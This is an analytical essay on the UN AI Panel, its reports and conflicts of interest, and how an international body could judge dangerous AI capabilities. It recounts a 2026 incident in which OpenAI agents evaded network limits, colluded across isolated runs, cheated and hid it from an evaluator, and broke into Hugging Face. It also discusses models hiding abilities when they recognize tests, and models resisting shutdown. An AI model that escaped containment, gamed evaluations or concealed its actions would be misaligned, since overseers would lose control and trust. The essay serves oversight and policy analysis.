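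The Panel must also stay out of military matters, so its July report leaves out autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemical or biological technology that concerns the military. This boundary is hard to draw for AI, because criminals, spies and armies can all use a model that finds software flaws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence in the order against Anthropic, a reason the Panel has no mandate to assess.

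Within these limits the Panel is unusually independent. The UN does not review or approve its findings, and members promise not to take instructions from any government. UN staff run the secretariat, but those who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. Governments therefore cannot delete passages they find awkward, as they can from an IPCC summary. But because no government has agreed to the text of the Panel's reports, any government can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 people.

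Governments could not agree on detailed principles for how the Panel should work and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports. At the February vote, Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

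### The International AI Safety Report

The Panel's closest counterpart is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts. The outside reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these labs could point out errors before publication.

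This arrangement makes clear who is responsible, but readers have to trust one person's judgment about what to include. The UN AI Panel spreads responsibility over 40 people from every region. That is preferable under procedural theory, but a reader who doubts a particular sentence cannot tell which members support it.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The Panel's July report repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including for two of its own main themes: that developers control most of the evidence about safety, and that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. This overlap does not make either claim wrong, but a government that hears the same warning from both bodies should not treat it as two independent warnings.

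### What the July report found

The Panel first met on March 3, 2026, and released its preliminary report on July 1. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Unlike the IPCC, it left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report shows small signs of haste. For example, the summary gives 60% as the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945, but the chapter behind it uses 1940 and limits the figure to the United States. An outside reviewer would probably have caught this discrepancy.

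The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that the danger of losing control of AI "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act. It found that current oversight cannot manage this danger adequately, partly because models can recognize safety tests and hide what they can do. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel noted that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which would make it harder for safeguards to keep up.

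These findings concern tendencies and the weakness of existing methods. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Its statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions is true but not very informative, because nobody can guarantee that a new airliner will not crash either. Passengers rely on evidence that crashes are extremely rare. A government deciding what to do about AI agents needs to know how far the evidence for their safety falls short of that standard, and the Panel did not adopt a scale like the IPCC's to express this.

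The Panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It listed the misuse of chemical and biological technology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions." It accepted that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but found that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood. This is a fair reading of the evidence. February's two trials of novices, for example, gave very different results.

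That caution appears near the end of the report. The summary at the front warns that AI may let novices do harm in fields including biotechnology, but omits the doubts about how large the danger is. A minister who reads only the summary could easily think the Panel was as worried about biology as about loss of control.

The Panel also declined to choose between economic forecasts. Conservative estimates of AI's contribution to productivity are under 1% over ten years, while output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply in one scenario of full automation.

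### What "broad consensus" could conceal

The report includes a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The Panel did not publish votes or name dissenters.

Suppose the report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejects three, for a total of 120 rejections. If the rejections are spread evenly, each finding has about one opponent, and a reader can safely treat all 100 as the Panel's view. If they all fall on the same six findings, each of those six is rejected by 20 members, half the Panel. The disclaimer would be accurate in both cases, so a reader cannot tell whether the Panel agrees about loss of control.

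Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report smooths over disagreements, although the Panel's mandate is to document them as well as consensus. This is only partly fair. The economy chapter sets out rival forecasts and explains that most differ in their assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. But the passages on loss of control give no comparable account of skeptics' views, even though experts disagree at least as much about that subject.

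The critics want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority views and give confidence levels for its findings. Confidence levels would also help the Panel build a track record, because a claim that something "grows significantly" can't be proved wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Ten days after the July report came out, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not notice it for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had found and contained an AI agent in its systems (Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*). On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that its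 agents were responsible.

The agents had been misbehaving since at least May, while OpenAI was training and evaluating them on cybersecurity tasks. Without a human directing the individual steps, they got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

The damage was limited. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports Hugging Face's finding that nobody had altered its public models, datasets or software. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to two tests of hacking ability.

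METR, the independent evaluator, published the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers. The datasets they reached fit this explanation but would also fit an attempt to cheat.

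The number of agents matters because a safeguard that works well against one agent can fail against many. Suppose a network barrier stops any one agent 99.9% of the time, and each agent tries once and independently. The chance that at least one of 1,200 gets through is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

Agents that share what they learn are more dangerous than this suggests, because one success can let the others in.

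AI agents also caused trouble outside Hugging Face. On July 19, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes thousands of agents that took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages there.

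### What the Panel inferred and what it would not predict

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on September 21, ten weeks after the attack, while world leaders were gathering at the UN. The Panel did no investigation of its own. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's summary of the brief, lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research.

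By loss of control, the brief means that people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio described three conditions that researchers had long thought could produce it:

1. an agent has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intend,
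2. it has the ability to pursue that goal, and
3. its environment lets it do so.

All three conditions were present at OpenAI, in a real system rather than a laboratory demonstration. The Panel accepted that the most obvious lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, which concerns the third condition, but it was more worried about the first. Training rewards an agent for high scores, so an agent may learn to score well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). The Panel inferred that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

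METR's evidence supports most of this inference. An agent that breaks into a company to find out how its work will be graded is pursuing something nobody wanted it to pursue. Whether this counts as a goal "of its own" is less clear, because caring about the score is close to what training rewarded. The harm to Hugging Face is much the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Better grading should help if agents pursue whatever training happens to reward, but if they develop goals that have little to do with their training, it may only teach them to hide those goals.

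Recorded Future, a security company, puts more emphasis on the failure of controls and notes that the agents' techniques were mostly familiar from human attacks. This is compatible with the Panel's account, because better network security would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face without changing what they were trying to do.

The Panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable, and it warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. By contrast, *'Warning shots' for AI* estimates that a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

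The press release goes further than the summary in one respect. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling," but a single incident at one company, even a serious one, is weak evidence for such a general claim.

The Panel deserves little credit for the timing of its July report, which warned about disobedient agents just before the attack became public. The agents had been breaking rules since May, many researchers had given the same warning, and the report would have been equally consistent with a summer in which nothing happened.

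### Members' employers, donors and sources of evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 40 people, at least six of whom work for companies that build or sell AI (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank and the Spanish company Multiverse Computing). None is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. Before governments had agreed on the Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That would have removed an obvious ground for criticism, but it would also have excluded the members from Google DeepMind and Meta, who probably know a good deal about how developers train and test models.

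A member can also have a conflict of interest when the Panel studies a competitor of their employer. Google DeepMind and Meta both compete with OpenAI, so a finding that embarrasses OpenAI could benefit them. There is no sign that this influenced the September brief. A published rule on when members must step aside would let outsiders check whether a member should have done so.

Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the July report. The donors were named (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth), but the amounts and any conditions were not. The critics stress that this is not evidence of capture. They compare the Panel with older bodies, whose rules differ widely. The table adds IARC, the cancer agency that assessed glyphosate:

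| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's disclosure form in a searchable database |
| WHO | Discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| IARC | Publishes interests about two months before a meeting and keeps experts with conflicts out of the evaluation |
| IPCC | Keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
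| UN AI Panel | Requires members to disclose conflicts, but the July report included no individual declarations |

The Panel's *FAQ* states that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It does not state who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them or what happens to a member who has a conflict. The Panel is very young, and the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for more than 20 years. But the IPCC adopted one only after the glacier error, and WHO was badly damaged by the undisclosed ties that journalists found after the H1N1 pandemic.

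The complaint became more specific in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts," which is better than denying them but does not help readers decide which findings to trust less. In a press release four days earlier, the Panel had stressed its independence from the UN but had not mentioned independence from industry.

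Such ties could bias a panel in either direction. A donor who expects to profit from a lab may prefer reassuring findings, and a tie of this kind would make the panel miss more dangers. A donor who supported a lab out of fear of AI may prefer alarming findings, and that kind of tie could make a steady panel too quick to raise alarms. People who use the findings therefore need to know what the ties are, not just that they exist.

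Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's evidence, and that problem is harder to fix. The Panel warned that developers design most safety tests and largely decide what to share with governments, yet it relied heavily on developers and people close to them for its claims about AI's abilities. Some of that evidence is stronger than its source suggests. The July report's account of AI finding software flaws draws partly on Anthropic, but also on Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Other programmers can inspect those fixes, unlike internal tests that leave no public trace.

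The critics also suspect that the emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophe reflects the research interests of prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* similarly objects that describing AI as learning from "experience" hides the people who build it. These critics think the Panel pays too little attention to the harm that existing systems do, whereas the American government thinks the Panel threatens innovation, so better disclosure would probably not satisfy both.

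Like most people who know this field well, the critics have interests of their own, which they disclosed. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### Whether anyone changed course because of the Panel

The attack and METR's report were both public before the September brief, so anyone who responded to either was not deferring to the Panel.

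Most of the early responses came too soon to have been made in deference to the panel. The FBI was involved in July. Alabama had opened an investigation by the end of August, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), and the European Union was investigating by early September. 80,000 Hours lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other labs and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

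OpenAI had also begun to change before the brief appeared. It acknowledged failures of transparency, and on August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). On September 20, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The Panel published its brief the next day, so the brief cannot have caused that decision.

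In any case, the Panel gave OpenAI little to defer to. Its facts came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, so the company already knew most of them, as a lab usually will when a scientific body depends on its disclosures. The Panel could offer an interpretation, but OpenAI had already reached part of it, calling the break-in a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

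California sued on November 16, eight weeks after the brief, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The July report could be useful to a court in judging foreseeability, because it documented the danger of disobedient agents before the attack on Hugging Face. But the state could also rely on the attack itself and METR's findings. To show that the Panel made a difference, someone would have to find an official or judge who was not persuaded by that evidence and then changed position because of the Panel.

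The American government is an unlikely candidate because it rejected the Panel's authority in February and its own investigators could learn about the attack without the UN's help.

China has been friendlier to the Panel, but has had to give up little. In February its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity building in developing countries as a "core issue." In July the state news agency Xinhua reported the Panel's findings without criticism, including Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Since the September brief concerned an American lab, China would have given up nothing by accepting it. A brief on a Chinese lab's agents would be a much better test of whether China accepts the Panel's judgment.

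Expertise theory predicts that the Panel will have the most influence on governments with few specialists of their own, of which there are many. The July report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Euronews (2026) reports that Guterres has said the Panel should let all states engage "on an equal footing." Governments with few specialists could use the Panel's findings when they decide which AI systems to buy or what to ask for at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but they have much less influence over how a lab in California trains its agents.

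## How an international body could rule on a contested dangerous capability

To set up a body that could settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5, governments would have to decide what it may examine, what each side must prove, and how it should handle disagreement among its own experts. In 2026 labs and evaluators tried out parts of such an arrangement, mostly under private contracts, and their experience offers some evidence about how it might work.

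### Access to models and records

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Safety also depends on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model cannot reveal these. Embedded evaluators work inside the lab, where they can see internal records and unreleased models and talk to staff.

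In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic had more control over an earlier METR review of part of a company report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It had the right to block that review entirely, although it did not redact any of it.

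OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The details vary, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes make clear:

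| Evaluator and lab | What the evaluator examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the lab's models and practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the lab's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
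| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the lab's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and bars results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access of an employee. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects the company from the spread of office gossip, but it could keep the public from learning about a problem like the one Boeing's test pilot found in the simulator. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards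 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

Critics doubt that evaluators who need a lab's permission to enter can act as inspectors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, and that the two organizations are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff.

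An international body could answer the first two objections with its own budget and a legal right of entry, which only host governments could grant. Until they do, the body could copy Transluce, which will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The social ties are harder to avoid because so few people can do this work, though the body could rotate its staff among labs, as some bank regulators do.

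One evaluator can already examine models from rival companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. All four companies are American, so the exercise did not test whether a lab would admit evaluators from a rival state.

The body would also have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the lab's own safety claims. This gives both sides something definite to argue about, but a lab could leave out the claim it is least sure of. EASA had the same problem with the 737 MAX when it concentrated on the features that others had pointed out. The evaluators therefore need the right to add claims to those the lab submits.

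### Evidence that only some people may see

Even after examining the evidence, an evaluator still has to convince people who haven't seen it. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, but their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks.

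Readers can do little to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

When a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give it the full report. His letter of December 4 accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Britain is a friendly country whose AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models. If its parliament cannot see the evidence, a UN body with Russian and Chinese members would probably have even less chance of seeing it.

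If reviewers can't see secret evidence, they have to rely on a public summary, and Anthropic's own reports show that a summary can leave out uncertainty. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched the company's best estimate, but only someone with both versions could see how much uncertainty it omitted.

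A body could combine the two methods by having reviewers with clearance read the private file and certify whether the public summary represents it and its uncertainties fairly. This resembles the tiered disclosure that Jackson and colleagues recommend. Everyone else would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters who picks them; reviewers cleared only by the US government would not persuade the Chinese government.

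The problem arose more sharply in December over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in it. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause the research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. In their reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced restrictions on who could see the findings but no pause. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

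Outsiders cannot check that reassurance, and an international panel would struggle to. Explaining the attack to a reviewer from a rival state could give that state a weapon before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. But keeping the details secret may only delay others from learning them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

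Companies could prove some claims by demonstration instead of disclosure. Outsiders could publish freshly encrypted messages, and the companies could decrypt the ones they can, without revealing how. Anyone could check the answers, and the results would show roughly which encryption systems need replacing first. The body could test hacking ability similarly, by building sealed networks and recording which ones the model enters. Neither method would have helped METR, because no single demonstration can prove that research has become twice as fast.

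### When a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may hide an ability it would use elsewhere. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) described this sort of behavior as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They took part as individuals, but labs in either the United States or China would find it hard to dismiss the problem as a foreign invention.

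Recognition does much more damage to reassuring rulings than to alarming ones. The steady body in the earlier example caught 80% of dangerous models and raised false alarms over 20% of safe ones. When it cleared a model, the chance of danger fell from 10% to 2.7%. Suppose half of the dangerous models it used to catch now recognize the test and hold back. It catches only 40%, and the chance of danger after a clearance is

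(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.7%.

The clearance has lost most of its value. By contrast, a model that breaks into a sealed network has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks.

A clearance still has some value even though a model may recognize that it is being tested, because evaluators can look for signs of recognition. They can read the model's reasoning, compare its behavior in obvious tests and ordinary work, and examine versions from earlier in training. These methods need the kind of access that embedded evaluators have been negotiating. None is certain to work, so a body should report a clearance as "we did not find this ability" and describe how hard it looked.

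### Replication by teams from rival states

If American and Chinese teams run the same test on a model and agree, it is hard to attribute the result to either country's interests. Joint testing has a Cold War precedent. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, and the two disagreed about how to measure an explosion from a distance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a blast. The treaty that set the limit came into force two years later.

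The nationality of a team affects what its result is worth. Suppose an American team is reluctant to raise the alarm about an American model, so it warns about 50% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A Chinese team is eager to, and warns about 90% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones. The model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If their errors are independent, the results should change that chance as follows:

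| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Only the Chinese team has reported, and it warns | 17% |
| Only the American team has reported, and it warns | 53% |
| Both warn | 67% |
| Only the American team has reported, and it clears the model | 5.5% |
| Only the Chinese team has reported, and it clears the model | 2.2% |

If the model is American, the American team's warnings and the Chinese team's reassurances are the more informative results, because each goes against the interests of the team's own country. For a Chinese model, the reverse would be true.

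No American lab is likely to give its best model to a Chinese team, and in June the US government barred all foreigners from two models. But the teams do not need a copy of the model to test it. Each could write half of the tests, and an operator that both governments accept could run them and return the scores. The teams could also practice on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper and Mindermann place these 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If the two teams reached the same conclusions about last year's models, a government would find it harder to reject the method when its own lab's model failed.

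### Published dissent

Readers cannot tell from the UN AI Panel's "broad consensus" how many members reject a finding. A body that rules on a particular model could publish the vote on each finding and have dissenters sign their reasons. The IPCC takes a milder approach, in which authors who cannot agree describe the competing interpretations. Bommasani reports that recorded comments also preserve dissent from authors and reviewers.

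Governments may want to dissent as well. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a council of 40 member states that would review the experts' report. Any state could add a footnote to record its objection, and two thirds of the council could change the text. The footnotes are a good idea because a government can register a complaint without deleting a finding, as governments do with the IPCC's summaries. The power to amend seems much riskier, because any 27 governments could rewrite a finding about a model that none of them had tested.

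Open disagreement makes a ruling easier to resist, because a lab that dislikes the ruling will quote the dissenters. But secret disagreement may be worse for the body if it leaks later. The body could also ask dissenters to state what result would change their minds, which would show everyone what test to run next, such as a larger trial.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

A body that issues a few rulings a year would need most of a decade to build a useful record. It could build one faster by publishing probabilities for many small, checkable events, such as whether a new model will break into at least half of a set of sealed networks. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score,

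average of (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the body gives an 80% chance to each of ten events and eight happen. It scores 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who was certain of all ten scores 0.20. The score therefore penalizes both timidity and overconfidence.

The body could inflate its record by forecasting only easy questions. To prevent this, outsiders should choose the questions, and the lab's own staff should answer them too. If the body predicted the results of a lab's model better than the people who built it, the lab would have a good reason to defer to the body, which it seldom has now. Fifty forecasts about one model are much weaker evidence of skill than fifty about different models, because a single misjudgment about that model can make them all wrong.

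### One body or several

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended that the UN run a broad process that closely involves governments, while independent scientists write a more technical annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments are more likely to accept reports they have helped to produce, but a technical group can work faster without them. The UN AI Panel and Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* now roughly resemble this arrangement, although the Panel is more independent of governments than the paper proposed.

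Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus. The glyphosate dispute supports this, since anyone who disliked IARC's answer could cite EFSA's. A single body would remove that option, but also the kind of check that EASA provided on the FAA.

A sensible compromise would be for the broad panel to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability and how to report it, while national institutes and independent evaluators run the tests. Any disagreements among the testers would then be about the same question. Shared definitions would not have prevented all of the glyphosate dispute, because IARC and EFSA used the same definitions and still interpreted the mouse studies differently.

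### Legal force without command

A body that cannot give orders may still influence people who can. The best-known example is the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires countries to justify rules stricter than the voluntary Codex standards and so links those standards to trade law.

That link gave countries a reason to contest Codex votes. In 1995 the commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban on such beef and won in 1998. Europe kept the ban anyway, and the United States imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The standard made it more expensive for Europe to disagree but did not persuade it to agree.

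The WTO's appeal judges also accepted in that case that a responsible government may sometimes rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. If an AI ruling had similar force, a signed dissent could protect a government that refused to follow the majority. This would give governments less reason to attack the body itself, though some people will see it as a loophole.

The EU's AI Act links expert judgment to legal action more weakly, which may suit AI better. If its scientific panel, made up of experts independent of AI developers, suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete EU-level risk, it can send a "qualified alert" with its reasons to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission may then demand documents and test the model. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the danger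 or, ultimately, withdraw the model from the European market.

The panel decides only that someone should investigate, much as the IAEA's inspectors leave the verdict to its Board. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if an alert automatically stopped sales, so the experts have less reason to wait for certainty. The drawback is that the Commission may ignore an alert, or may hesitate to act against an American company during a trade dispute. A deadline for a public answer would help. An international body's findings could enter the same system without a new treaty, because the panel is free to cite them in an alert.

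### An international AI agency and the Manchester Compact

More ambitious proposals would give an international agency some authority of its own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, assigns the scientific work and the enforcement to separate institutions. One would establish what experts agree on. Another would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, as agencies do in aviation and nuclear energy. According to the paper, politics and a shortage of research would hamper the first, and the second would have difficulty keeping up with AI and persuading countries to join.

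*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The network could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The same people would then assess the danger and decide what to do about it, so a lab that wanted to avoid a pause would have a strong reason to attack their science. Supporters can reply that findings without consequences have often achieved little, as WHO's experience with travel bans shows.

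Trade restrictions may partly solve the problem of persuading countries to join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an agency certify countries rather than companies, and that members restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack a certificate. The Montreal Protocol used a similar threat. Such a threat would work less well against the United States, because many countries now depend on American AI.

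In a more modest effort, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

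The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it has no inspectors, works by consensus and cannot bind its members. A promise of "independent checks" could be met by anything from an arrangement like METR's six desks at Anthropic to a press release. The compact would help a future assessment body most if governments used it to agree on something specific, such as what must happen within 30 days of a warning.

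### Thresholds and the burden of proof

People accept a rule more readily before they know whom it will hurt. A body should therefore set its danger threshold before a dispute, along with the test, how to analyze the results, and which side loses if they are unclear. A threshold alone, even one as well defined as "twice as fast", would not have settled the argument about Anthropic's research, because METR's estimates fell both above and below a factor of two.

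Anthropic and METR have disagreed about whether Anthropic should have given an early warning about its July models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so both of METR's judgments can be right.

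Treaty proposals often use computing power to decide which models deserve attention, because governments can measure it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. An international body can use a threshold to choose which models to examine, but crossing it does not establish that a model is dangerous. Algorithms also improve, so training an equally capable model takes less computing power each year. Some proposals would therefore revise the threshold annually, and one would do so every couple of months.

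Revising the threshold creates an opening for lobbying, especially if a lab is about to cross it. The body can limit this by revising on a fixed schedule and applying each change only to later models.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as randomized trials with novices. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should instead have to provide affirmative evidence of safety. The same data can lead to opposite rulings depending on which approach is used.

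### Ruling on an invented trial

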